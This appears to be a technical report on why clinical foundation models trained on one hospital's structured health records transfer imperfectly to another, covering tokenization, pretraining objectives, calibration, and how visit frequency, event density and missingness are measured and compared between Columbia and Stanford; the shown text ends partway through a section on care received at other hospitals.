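# How differences in record density and healthcare use between hospitals affect the transfer of clinical foundation models

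## Hospital records and the models trained on them

A clinical foundation model is a machine-learning model that researchers train on the records of a large number of patients, without telling it which outcome to predict, and then reuse for many tasks, such as predicting death in hospital, readmission or a new diagnosis of diabetes. The models in this report use structured electronic health records, which contain timestamped diagnosis codes, test results, medication orders and visits, but not doctors' notes or scans. Much of these models' appeal is that hospitals can share them. A hospital with few patients or little computing power (the target hospital) could take a model from a larger one (the source hospital) and use it on its own patients. But hospitals differ in how often patients appear in their records, how many entries each visit produces, and what never reaches the record, so a model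 trained at one hospital learns from data shaped by that hospital's habits.

In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) took a model pretrained on Stanford's records and tested it, unchanged, on those of Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York. The average Columbia patient has entries on about 118 separate days per year, against about 29 in a public sample of Stanford's records. A patient with 118 such days is therefore ordinary at Columbia, but at Stanford would be well above average and probably very ill. The rest of this report examines whether a model can still work well after that kind of change, and what to do if it cannot.

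### From a record to a sequence of tokens

A structured record is a list of events in chronological order. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024), the study that produced the Stanford model, represents each event as a triple (t, c, v) of a time, a medical code and a value that may be empty. *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, uses the same triple and contrasts it with the older practice of picking a fixed set of variables, cutting time into regular intervals and filling the empty cells with estimates. A list of events doesn't need these estimates, so it preserves the gaps and any information they carry about the patient or the hospital.

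Here is a short record for an invented patient.

| Time | Recorded event | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:00 | Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes | none |
| 3 March, 09:40 | Test: blood glucose | 182 mg/dL |
| 3 March, 09:42 | Prescription: metformin | none |
| 14 April, 10:00 | Test: blood glucose | 131 mg/dL |

The model's input consists of tokens, each an item from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The diagnosis and the prescription have no numeric value, so each code becomes one token. The glucose results need an extra step because no vocabulary can hold every possible number. The usual method sorts all glucose results in the pretraining data, divides them into ten groups of equal size (deciles), and replaces each result with a single token for its group. If 182 falls in group 9 and 131 in group 6, those results become the tokens "glucose, group 9" and "glucose, group 6".

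That leaves time. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, compared several schemes, one of which has thirteen tokens for gaps, running from "5 to 15 minutes" up to "6 months", with the last repeated for longer absences. The 40 minutes before the first glucose test become "15 minutes to 1 hour". The two minutes before the prescription fall below the five-minute floor and get no token. The six weeks before the April test become "1 to 3 months". Leaving aside the age and sex tokens that open every sequence in this scheme, the patient now looks like this:

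type 2 diabetes → gap of 15 min to 1 h → glucose, group 9 → metformin → gap of 1 to 3 months → glucose, group 6

This scheme turns four events into six tokens. Splitting each test into one token for the code and another for the value would make eight. When Guo and colleagues split tests this way in children's records from Toronto, without gap tokens, the pretraining data grew from 169 million tokens to 332 million, while the vocabulary shrank from 25,263 to 10,889. The Stanford model uses only the order of events, so the patient's record is four tokens long and the model's input doesn't distinguish the six weeks before the April test from the two minutes before the prescription. Wornow and colleagues tried gap tokens, found that they tended to lower performance, and left them out of their best model.

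A model also keeps its context window, vocabulary and cut-points for test values when it is moved to a new hospital. The context window, the length of history the model can take in, reached 16,384 tokens in the longest versions that Wornow and colleagues trained. Where each visit leaves more entries, the same window covers less of a patient's past. For the vocabulary, Wornow and colleagues kept 39,811 of the hundreds of thousands of candidate tokens in Stanford's records, dropping mostly rare ones, and then added seven for special purposes. Events outside the vocabulary are dropped before the model receives the sequence. Code coverage, the share of the target hospital's recorded events that the vocabulary can represent, therefore limits what the model can use there. Because the cut-points also stay the same, a glucose of 182 remains "group 9" at the target hospital, even if most patients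 there have results that high.

### Pretraining objectives

Pretraining needs no labels because the record supplies its own answers. In next-event prediction, the commonest form, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the total

L = −Σ ln p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ),

where xᵢ₊₁ is the token that did come next. If the model gives metformin a probability of 0.5 after the first glucose test, that step adds −ln 0.5 = 0.69 to the loss. A probability of 0.05 would add 3.00. The Stanford model learned in this way.

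Masked prediction hides some events and has the model reconstruct them from the events before and after. When metformin is hidden, the model can use both the March and April glucose results to predict it. Two of the six models in the Columbia benchmark, CEHR-BERT and CORE-BEHRT, use this objective.

A third approach predicts when an event will happen. MOTOR, also in the benchmark, predicts the time until each of about 8,000 codes next appears. It divides the future into intervals and estimates a constant rate for each code within each interval. At a rate of λ per year, the chance that a code has not appeared after t years is e^(−λt), so a rate of 0.5 gives a 61% chance that the code does not appear within a year. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the idea to measured values with an objective called ORA, which jointly models when a test will happen and what the result will be. The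 paper reports that ORA produces better representations than next-event prediction across several datasets and model designs.

ORA is based on the argument that most existing models miss part of the observation process, meaning the decisions and routines that determine what a hospital measures and records, when, and for whom. All of these objectives, including ORA, use recorded events as targets. Whether a metformin record follows a glucose result of 182 within minutes depends on the patient's diabetes, but also on whether the clinic prescribes at the first visit and whether its prescriptions reach the database. The loss does not separate the effect of the disease from the effect of local prescribing and recording practices, and a model that has learned both will score better at the source hospital than one that has learned only the effect of the disease.

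### Three ways to use a model elsewhere

Frozen transfer leaves every weight of the pretrained model unchanged. The model turns a patient's history into a list of numbers (768 in the Columbia benchmark). A logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, is then trained on local patients with known outcomes. Papers often call this linear probing. Jeanselme and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples from 100 to 100,000. Even a frozen model therefore gets some local adjustment, because the classifier can adapt to differences such as a higher local readmission rate. But the classifier cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the list of numbers.

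Fine-tuning also adds a classifier, but training updates all of the model's weights as well as the classifier's. It needs local labels and produces a separate copy of the model for each task. Continued pretraining resumes the original training, with the same objective, on the target hospital's records. It needs no labels and produces one adapted model that can serve every task.

The alternative to all three is to train a new model locally. Computing time is hardly an obstacle for a large centre like Columbia. On a server with four Nvidia H100 processors, the final pretraining run of the Mamba architecture (the design of the Stanford model) on Columbia's records took 1.9 days. Searching for good fine-tuning settings for a single task, stroke, took between 0.3 and 1.8 days, depending on the model. But a small hospital does not have Columbia's four million patients to train on, so a borrowed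 model would matter most there.

### Scoring the predictions

In an example with five patients, the model predicted readmission risks of 0.7 and 0.4 for the two who were readmitted and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three who were not.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. There are six such pairs here, and the model ranks five of them correctly. In the sixth, the patient with the outcome scores 0.4 and the patient without it scores 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

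Log loss is the penalty used in pretraining, applied to the final prediction. For each patient, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. The patient with a risk of 0.7 who was readmitted contributes −ln 0.7 = 0.36, and the patient with a risk of 0.1 who was not readmitted contributes −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The average over all five patients is 0.46.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the outcome. In the small example, the average prediction of 0.38 is close to the actual rate of 0.40. Halving every prediction leaves the ranking and therefore the AUROC unchanged, so a study that reports only AUROC would miss the error. However, the average prediction falls to 0.19, less than half the actual rate, and the log loss rises to 0.62.

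Among the six foundation models and the best conventional baseline at Columbia, MOTOR had the best average rank for discrimination (1.79) but the second worst for calibration (4.71). Jeanselme and colleagues note that the calibration differences were small with 100,000 labelled examples. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups patients by predicted risk and averages the gaps between prediction and outcome, and with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and the outcome coded as 0 or 1.

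### The records that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of databases. The Stanford model was trained on 2.57 million patients and 3.5 billion events. The median patient has 121 events and the mean is 1,364, so a minority of heavy users supplies most of the training data. Wornow and colleagues describe the source only as an academic medical centre, but Jeanselme and colleagues identify it as Stanford. Jeanselme and colleagues based their comparison of recording on EHRSHOT, a public subset of 6,739 patients, so the figure of 29 days a year describes that subset and may differ for the full pretraining population.

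Columbia's records cover about 6.7 million patients from 1986 to 2023 and include primary care, specialist clinics, emergency visits and hospital stays. MIMIC-IV is narrower, covering patients who came through the emergency department or intensive care at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). *M3*, a paper on a tool for querying MIMIC-IV, gives the dataset's current size as 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 intensive care stays. Researchers anywhere can apply for access, which helps explain why so many studies use it.

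eICU collects intensive care records from many US hospitals. According to the documentation of MEDS, a data standard for medical records, eICU links a person's data only within one hospital admission. Someone admitted three times therefore appears as three patients, each with a short past.

The SickKids records come from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and begin in June 2018, when the hospital's current record system went live. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023) used records from 1.8 million SickKids patients alongside MIMIC-IV. Guo and colleagues later pretrained on 2.03 million SickKids patients with 169 million events, and separately on 340,000 MIMIC-IV patients with 179 million. SickKids patients therefore averaged about 84 events each, and MIMIC-IV patients about 526. The two hospitals differ in patient age, severity of illness and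 recording practice, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these.

### What shared formats standardise

To run one model on two hospitals' data, researchers first need the data in the same form. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model defines a set of tables, such as visits, conditions, drug exposures and measurements, and the standard codes to use in them, such as SNOMED codes for diagnoses. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) requires only one row per measurement, with columns for the patient, the time, the code and any numeric value. OHDSI (2026), the research network behind OMOP, lists converters to MEDS from OMOP, MIMIC-IV and eICU. According to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*, 21 institutions in 12 countries have adopted MEDS.

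MEDS makes training code portable, but its designers deliberately did not standardize vocabularies. Its documentation advises users to assume that medical codes are specific to the institution unless told otherwise. Converting OMOP data to MEDS can even undo earlier standardization because the usual tool, as Jeanselme and colleagues point out, uses the hospital's original codes in preference to OMOP's standard ones. Two hospitals can therefore have valid MEDS files that share few tokens.

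Neither format determines how much a hospital records. OMOP includes an observation period for each patient, and HL7's *Logical Model* of that table defines it as a span in which events are expected to be recorded and the absence of a record indicates that nothing happened. No format can enforce this expectation. If the invented patient had a third glucose test at a clinic across town, her record would not include it, and under the OMOP convention its absence would indicate that the test never happened.

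Two hospitals can record the same test as different numbers of events. In the SickKids data, a laboratory test can appear as three events, for the order, the sample collection and the result, whereas MIMIC-IV has no equivalent information on these stages. Guo and colleagues converted both datasets to OMOP codes and the MEDS format. Keeping the stages of tests, procedures and medications in the SickKids data increased the number of pretraining tokens for the same care by about a third, from 169 million to 226 million.

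## How visit frequency, event density and missing data are measured

Researchers compare how much two hospitals record by counting something in each patient's record and dividing the count by the time the hospital observed that patient. They have to choose what to count and how to define the observation time. In the main published comparison, between Columbia and Stanford, which hospital appears to record more depends on these choices.

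### Active days and recorded events

An active day is a day on which a patient has at least one recorded event. Suppose patient i has Dᵢ active days and Eᵢₖ recorded events of type k (diagnoses, say, or laboratory tests) over Yᵢ years of observation. The patient's healthcare utilisation is

Uᵢ = Dᵢ / Yᵢ

and the patient's record density for events of type k is

Rᵢₖ = Eᵢₖ / Yᵢ.

Adding Rᵢₖ over all types gives the total record density, which has no upper limit. Utilisation cannot exceed 366 days a year, because each day counts only once however much happens on it.

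The invented patient with diabetes had four recorded events on two days. If the hospital observed her for one year, her utilisation was 2 active days per year and her total density was 4 events per year. If each test had appeared as three events, as it can in the SickKids data, her density would have doubled to 8 and her utilisation would have stayed at 2.

Active days differ from visits. A week in hospital is one visit but about seven active days, and a blood result that comes back the next morning can add an active day when the patient was at home.

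Events per active day is a patient's total events divided by her active days. For the invented patient, it is 2. This ratio measures how much a hospital records on days when it records anything. It does not depend on Yᵢ, the hardest of these quantities to establish.

### Columbia against Stanford

In an appendix to the Columbia benchmark, Jeanselme and colleagues give yearly means per patient for both hospitals. The last row and last column below are calculated from their figures.

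| Yearly mean per patient | Columbia | Stanford | Columbia ÷ Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | 118.4 | 28.6 | 4.1 |
| Conditions (diagnoses) | 98.9 | 57.4 | 1.7 |
| Medications | 84.3 | 133.2 | 0.63 |
| Procedures | 45.8 | 85.6 | 0.54 |
| Laboratory tests | 817.0 | 1,717.5 | 0.48 |
| Sum of the four event types | 1,046.0 | 1,993.7 | 0.52 |

Columbia has four times as many active days as Stanford but only about half as many events, so its records are fuller by utilisation but sparser by density. A reader who looked only at the first row would expect a Stanford model to be applied to much busier records at Columbia, while the last row alone would suggest the opposite.

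Laboratory tests make up 78% of Columbia's total and 86% of Stanford's, so total density mostly measures how many laboratory results a hospital stores. Other types of event don't always follow the same pattern as the total. The average Columbia patient has 98.9 recorded conditions a year, compared with 57.4 at Stanford, although the benchmark's text describes Stanford's records as denser for every type of event.

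The description does hold per active day. Dividing each yearly mean by the mean number of active days gives 0.8 conditions per active day at Columbia and 2.0 at Stanford. The figures are 0.7 and 4.7 for medications, 0.4 and 3.0 for procedures, and 6.9 and 60.1 for laboratory tests. Over the four types together, Stanford has 69.7 events per active day, nearly eight times Columbia's 8.8, although its patients have fewer active days.

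### How Stanford's patients were chosen

The Stanford means come from the public subset, EHRSHOT, whose patients are not typical of Stanford patients. Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) assembled it so that other researchers could test models on 15 prediction tasks.

The team started from 3.67 million patients. Many of the outcomes they wanted to predict, such as pancreatic cancer or a transfer to intensive care, are rare, and a random sample of a few thousand people would have contained almost no cases. So for each task they looked for 128 patients with the outcome in each of the training, validation and test sets, then added patients without it. For the rare outcomes, they kept about five negative examples for every positive one. For each new task, they prioritised patients they had already picked, which favours people who qualify for several tasks. They also dropped everyone with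 fewer than ten recorded events.

Nine of the 15 tasks make predictions during a hospital admission or at discharge, so patients seen only in outpatient clinics could not enter the dataset through them. Five others predict laboratory results and are more likely to include patients who have many. In the test set for the low blood sugar task, 1,970 patients have 100,568 glucose results, an average of 51 each.

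Wornow and colleagues report a mean of 6,174 events and 136 visits per patient in the public dataset, compared with 706 events and 28 visits in the general Stanford patient population from which these patients were chosen. The chosen patients therefore have 8.7 times as many events and 4.9 times as many visits.

These are totals over a whole record, so they cannot correct the yearly means exactly. If both groups were observed for the same length of time, dividing Stanford's 1,994 events a year by 8.7 would leave about 230, less than a quarter of Columbia's figure. The chosen patients are sicker and probably have longer records, which would make the right divisor smaller. But a divisor of only 1.9 would eliminate Stanford's lead, so the published means do not establish that Stanford records more events per patient-year than Columbia. The gap in active days would probably widen after correction,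 because Stanford's 28.6 also describes its heavier users.

The comparison of events per active day is less affected by this problem. The selected patients have about 45 events per visit, and the wider Stanford population has about 25. Scaling the selected patients' 69.7 events per active day down in the same proportion gives about 39, compared with 8.8 at Columbia. This estimate is rough because it uses visits as a proxy for active days, but it would have to be more than four times too high to reverse the order.

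### The length of observation

Every yearly figure also depends on Yᵢ. In insurance data, Yᵢ is the time a person was enrolled, but hospital records have no enrollment dates. A patient who stops coming may be well, may have moved or may have changed hospitals, and the record looks the same in each case.

The starting point chosen for a patient's timeline can by itself change event density many times over. The EHRSHOT paper reports a mean "timeline length" of 59 years, measured from a patient's birth to their last recorded event. Dividing 6,174 events by 59 years gives about 105 events per year, but the benchmark's yearly total for the same patients is 1,994. Both figures are events per year, but the first is much lower because most of those 59 years passed before Stanford had any record of the patient.

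The benchmark's yearly figure for MIMIC-IV, 16,816.6, has the opposite error. It is an extrapolated count of events, not of active days, since a year has at most 366 days. For example, a patient with 138 events during a three-day stay has 138 × 365 / 3, or about 16,800, events per year, although the hospital recorded only three days and nobody is treated at that pace for a year. On this measure, MIMIC-IV is about eight times denser than the Stanford sample. But Wornow and colleagues calculate that, over whole records, their Stanford patients have 2.3 times as many events each as those in MIMIC-IV.

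For records that span many visits, researchers need a rule for when observation stops. The simplest rule counts the time from the first recorded event to the last. OHDSI's *How to define observation periods for EHR data* adds 60 days after the last event, on the assumption that a patient with a complication would return to the same hospital within that time. It also closes the period when a patient has no events for 548 days or more, and opens a new one at the next event. A single event is enough to create a period. HERON-UK's *Creating observation periods*, the convention of a British network of health databases, is more generous. It starts observation at the first record and continues it until death, a maximum age, a move out of the region or the date of data extraction.

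The table applies these rules, and a variant that adds 180 days, to a person who came to the hospital on a single day and to the patient with diabetes, whose two active days were 42 days apart. The last rule assumes that the hospital extracted its data ten years after the first visit.

| Observation runs from the first event to | Active days per year, one visit | Active days per year, two visits |
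|---|---|---|
| the last event | 365 | 17 |
| 60 days after the last event | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 180 days after the last event | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| the extraction of the data | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Under the first rule, the person who came once has the highest possible utilisation, 21 times that of the person who came twice. The other rules rank the two people correctly, but the values they give differ from rule to rule by a factor of up to 60.

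Gaps have a similar effect on longer records. In an example from the OHDSI guidance, a patient has regular events from January 2010 to June 2012, none for the next six years, and regular events again from October 2018 until the data end in September 2020. The observation time is about 4.5 years without the gap and 10.7 years with it. If this patient had 60 active days in all, the rate would be about 13 a year without the gap and fewer than 6 with it. The guidance leaves the gap out because a patient with no recorded events for six years has probably been getting care somewhere else.

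### Testing the rules against known enrolment

Researchers can check such rules on insurance data by ignoring the enrolment dates, rebuilding the observation periods from events alone and comparing the result with actual enrolment. Blacketer, Ryan and colleagues did this in *Estimating Observable Time in the Absence of Defined Enrollment* (2023), using a large database of US claims. They varied the longest gap allowed between events within a period (180 to 2,190 days) and the time added after the last event (0 to 180 days). For each combination, they calculated the incidence rates (new cases per person-year) of 15 conditions.

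For the three conditions the researchers plotted, including heart attack, periods that bridged gaps of up to 180 days gave rates 1.5 to 3 times the true ones. With no time added after the last event, the rates stayed too high however long the permitted gap was. With 180 days added, the rates matched the true ones when the permitted gap was 600 to 900 days, or 900 to 1,250 days if the researchers left out drug dispensings and so had fewer events. When the permitted gap was 2,000 days or more, the periods were too long and the rates were regularly too low.

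Utilisation and density, like incidence rates, are counts divided by observed time, so observation periods that are too short should inflate them as well. Blacketer and colleagues counted only people with at least 365 days of prior continuous observation, which a person with one visit could never have under any of their rules. A mean over all of a hospital's patients would include these people, so the inflation could be worse than threefold.

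*Comparative Evaluation of Methods for Defining Observation Periods in Healthcare Databases* (Blacketer, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by the same group, covered 11 databases, five of them built from visits rather than enrolment. Counting from first event to last came close to the true rates in some claims databases and missed them in others. For visit-based data without pharmacy records, the study recommends bridging gaps of up to 1,460 days and adding 180 days at the end if the median patient is under 70. For older populations, it recommends bridging gaps of up to 548 days and adding 30. OHDSI's 548 and 60 days are much stricter than the recommendation for a typical general hospital, and would give higher yearly figures. These windows do not necessarily apply to every setting, because the researchers chose them to reproduce incidence rates in insured populations, and people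 seek care from an insurer's whole network more regularly than from any one hospital.

### Could short periods explain Columbia's 118 days?

Columbia patients average 118.4 active days a year, so they have a recorded event on nearly one day in three. That is not far below the 156 days for someone on dialysis three times a week, which is surprising because the database also includes primary care and people who came only once.

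A mean of individual rates is very sensitive to patients observed for very short periods. If one patient has 100 active days over ten years and another has one active day in a single day of observation, their rates are 10 and 365 active days per year, and the mean is 187.5. Dividing all active days by all observed time gives a pooled rate of 10.1.

The same arithmetic can produce the whole difference between the hospitals. Suppose that a share p of Columbia's patients have one active day, scored as 365 per year, and that the rest have Stanford's average of 28.6. The mean is then

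365p + 28.6(1 − p),

which equals 118.4 when p is 0.27. If about a quarter of Columbia's patients had come once, and the calculation ran from first event to last, Columbia would appear to have four times Stanford's utilisation even though its other patients were no busier at all. Stanford's sample would be largely immune, because its selection rules removed most people with so little in their records.

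It is unclear whether this happened, because the README for the benchmark's code, *FoMoH*, has no formula for utilisation and no rule for patients with a single visit. If the benchmark followed OHDSI's guidance, a single visit would count as 6 active days a year and would lower the mean instead.

According to the README, patients need at least two years of prior observation to be included in the tasks that predict death in hospital, readmission and long stays. A mean inflated by one-day records would therefore be of little use for describing the patients in those three tasks. Comparing the Columbia patients in each task with the Stanford patients on whom the model was trained would be more useful for studying transfer.

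### Measures of missingness

Missingness also has several measures, which can give very different answers about the same record. For a test k, the patient-level measure is

1 − (patients with at least one result for k) / (all patients).

The window-level measure divides each patient's observation into equal stretches of time, such as months, and takes

(windows without a result for k) / (all windows).

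A field-level measure of missing data is the share of recorded events that lack a field, such as results with no number or no unit.

The patient with diabetes had two glucose results in a year, so glucose is not missing at the patient level. By month, it is missing from 10 of 12 windows (83%), and by week from 50 of 52 (96%). If the hospital extends her observation period to ten years and records no further events, glucose is missing from 98% of monthly windows. A longer observation period therefore lowers utilisation and raises window-level missingness, even when the recorded events stay the same.

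To use the patient and window measures, researchers must also decide who should have had the test. Nearly everyone without diabetes will lack a result for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and it would be odd to call most of their records incomplete. Restricting the calculation to people with a diabetes diagnosis gives a more useful number, but it depends on the hospital having recorded the diagnosis. Neither measure distinguishes a test that nobody ordered from one that another clinic performed or one whose result never reached the database.

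Jeanselme and colleagues report that 14.3% of laboratory tests at Columbia have no value and 5.3% have no unit. If the missing values are spread evenly, about 117 of the average patient's 817 tests a year have no value. A model that turns test results into deciles can learn only that these tests took place. A number without a unit may be put in the wrong decile, because the same blood glucose is 182 in milligrams per decilitre and 10.1 in millimoles per litre. *FoMoH* converted laboratory results to common units before training, but converting a result with no unit involves guessing what the unit was.

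These percentages, like density, depend on what counts as an event. If a hospital stored three events for each test and only the result had a value, two-thirds of those events would have no value even if every result were complete.

Race is missing for 61.7% of Columbia's patients and 43% of Stanford's full population of 3.67 million patients. In EHRSHOT, which selects Stanford patients with long and busy records, it is missing for only 23%, because staff had more chances to ask these patients. This selection accounts for about half of the difference between Columbia and EHRSHOT.

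A low missingness rate can also result from how the data are coded. In the same Stanford population, every patient is recorded as either Hispanic or non-Hispanic, even though race is unknown for more than 1.5 million of them. The database probably records patients with missing ethnicity as non-Hispanic, which would reduce the measured missingness to zero but introduce an unknown number of wrong entries.

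### Fairer comparisons

The mean is a poor summary when a minority of patients account for most of the data, as at Stanford. In EHRSHOT, the largest record has 199,913 events, which alone raises the mean across all 6,739 patients by about 30 events. The median is much less sensitive to such records. It is also less sensitive to patients with one-day records, provided they are a minority, because it stays the same whether an extreme patient's annual visit rate is calculated as 50 or 365. When most patients came only once, the median depends on the observation rule as heavily as the mean does.

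A distribution is better than a single summary figure, because two hospitals can have the same median and still differ at the extremes. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of active days and of events, and the share of patients with only one active day, would show whether Columbia's 118.4 reflects frequent care for most patients or a cluster of patients at 365. If researchers want a single yearly rate, dividing total active days by total observed time across all patients keeps short records from dominating it.

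Events per active day is calculated without using the observation period, and it provides the strongest evidence of a difference between Columbia and Stanford. The published means allow only a rough estimate, because dividing one mean yearly rate by another gives extra weight to patients with short observation periods. The direct calculation divides each patient's events by their active days and reports the median and spread. It should also treat event types separately, so that laboratory tests do not dominate the result.

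Event densities are comparable only if the hospitals clean their data the same way. The EHRSHOT paper gives a mean of 707 events per patient for the 2,567,450 Stanford patients in its pretraining set. The pretraining data for the Stanford model tested at Columbia have the same number of patients but a mean of 1,364, nearly twice as high. Duplicate entries may account for part of the gap. For EHRSHOT, Wornow and colleagues deleted codes that repeated in sequence on the same day, and entries without a value where the same code also appeared with one. Two hospitals that differed only in whether they took this step could seem to differ twofold in density. A fair comparison of Columbia with Stanford would apply the same cleaning procedure and observation rule to both databases. It would also either use all 3.67 million Stanford patients or apply EHRSHOT's selection rules to Columbia's patients.

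## Why hospitals record different amounts about similar patients

Two hospitals' records can contain different amounts of data even when researchers clean them in the same way and apply the same observation rule. Part of the difference comes from the patients, because sicker people need more care. The rest depends on which tests doctors order, where else patients go for care, and how staff and software record the care each hospital provides.

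Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, group the causes of such differences by where they arise, though the groups can overlap. Population-level shifts are differences in the patients, such as their age, illnesses and access to the hospital. A second group covers what institutions do: whom they admit and how they treat them (exposure), whose data they hold (selection), and how they measure and record (observation). Definition-level shifts change what an entry means. COVID-19, for instance, had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so earlier cases appear as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

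The right remedy for a model that fails at a new hospital depends on the cause. In the paper's fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Researchers first try importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training patients who most resemble the second hospital's patients. This could help if those patients only differed in being older. It fails here because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different data for the same patient, so the researchers need to recalibrate the measurements instead.

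### Illness

To test whether sicker patients have fuller records, researchers need a measure of illness that doesn't depend on how full the record is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) used the class that anaesthetists assign before a procedure, from 1 (healthy) to 4 (severe disease that constantly threatens life). This class depends only partly on the hospital's record, because anaesthetists also examine the patient, talk to the family and look at records from elsewhere.

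The study counted the days with laboratory results and the days with medication orders in the year before the anaesthetic for 10,000 patients from Columbia and two affiliated hospitals. Class 1 patients averaged 2.9 days with laboratory results, and class 4 patients averaged 9.4. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many laboratory days as class 1 patients and 6.85 times as many medication days.

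Pregnancy is an exception. Patients with pregnancy-related diagnoses made up 19% of the sample and averaged 6.3 laboratory days, more than the 5.7 of patients with severe disease (class 3), presumably because of routine prenatal testing. A hospital with a large maternity unit could therefore have many full records of healthy people. The supplementary table *Negative Binomial Regression Excluding Pregnant Patients and Living Organ Donors* gives a higher laboratory ratio of 6.34.

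These counts also cast doubt on the 118 active days per year in the Columbia benchmark. Rusanov and colleagues used the same one-year window for everyone, so patients with a single visit could not inflate the average. Across all four classes, patients averaged about 4.0 laboratory days and 2.4 medication days, which makes at most 6.4 days with either. Counting visits, diagnoses and procedures would raise the figure, and the study excluded people who had had another anaesthetic in the previous year. But these differences seem unlikely to explain an eighteenfold gap. Short observation periods more plausibly explain much of the benchmark's figure.

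A model should respond to real differences in illness between patients, but hospitals record different amounts of data for the same level of illness. Rasmussen-Torvik, Furmanchuk and colleagues, in *The effect of number of healthcare visits on study sample selection*, examined 2016 records from three health systems in the American Midwest. Among patients aged 46 to 65 with at least two visits that year, 0.13% had a heart attack code at one system and 0.32% at another. Among those with at least six visits, the figures were 0.22% and 0.44%. Requiring six visits instead of two therefore raised the rate by about 70% at the first system and 38% at the second. Heart attack codes were more common among frequent visitors at both systems, but a model that learned this relationship at one would misjudge its strength at the other.

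Practices also differ in how soon patients return. In *Denominators Matter*, which covers 1.8 million patients, the median time from a patient's first visit of the year to the next was 46, 56 or 66 days, depending on the practice. A shorter interval could mean that a practice has sicker patients or that it schedules follow-up earlier, and the medians alone don't show which.

### Test orders as a signal

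A test appears in the record only if someone orders it, and that decision often reflects what a doctor suspects. *Illustrating Informed Presence Bias in Electronic Health Records Data* (Phelan, Bhavsar and Goldstein, 2017) uses the term "informed presence" for the biases that arise because what a health system records about patients depends on their interactions with it.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two large Boston hospitals over one year. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they examined whether having the test at all predicted survival three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. It did for 233 tests. Having the test was associated with a higher risk of death for 211 of these and a lower risk for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests typical of routine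 checkups.

The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same kind) as predictors. One or both improved predictions for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). In the same analysis of readmission within 30 days, timing was better for 56 of 70 tests.

White blood cell counts show how large the effect can be:

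| White blood cell count | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal test result at 4 am had worse survival than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was in hospital or at an outpatient clinic explained only some of the association between the hour of the test and survival. The models were deliberately simple and each used only one kind of test, so timing might add less to a model that also includes the patient's diagnoses and medications.

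Agniel and colleagues pooled data from their two hospitals and did not test whether the signal was the same at each, though it could easily differ. If a hospital drew blood from every inpatient at 4 am for the morning ward round, the hour of the test would be a weak indicator of how ill an inpatient was. The Stanford model uses only the order of events, so the hour of a test would not affect its predictions. Whether a test was done and how many times it was repeated would affect them, and both also depend on local routines.

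*Informed presence in electronic health record data* (Vader, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven testing can distort an association. The study examined whether steroid use was associated with cytomegalovirus in the blood of 271 children with organ transplants, some of whom doctors tested for the virus more often than others. An ordinary analysis found a rate of cytomegalovirus 1.83 times as high with steroids. Weighting the data to account for testing frequency reduced the ratio to 1.37. The drop is in the expected direction, but the study is small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (1.02 to 3.28 and 0.73 to 2.57).

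Differences in test ordering therefore reflect both differences between patients and differences in hospital practice. A hospital may order an extra test because a patient looks unwell or because its protocol requires the test for everyone. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on separating these two causes using records alone. The next section discusses those limits.

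### Care at other hospitals

A patient can be ill, see doctors often and still have a thin record at any one hospital. To find out how much a hospital misses, researchers link its records to insurance claims, which list the care an insurer paid for wherever it took place. They usually average two proportions:

capture = ½ × (outpatient visits in the record / outpatient visits in claims + admissions in the record / admissions in claims).

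If a hospital records 2 of a patient's 10 outpatient visits and her only admission, the score is (0.2 + 1) / 2, or 60%, although the record contains 3 of her 11 encounters (27%).

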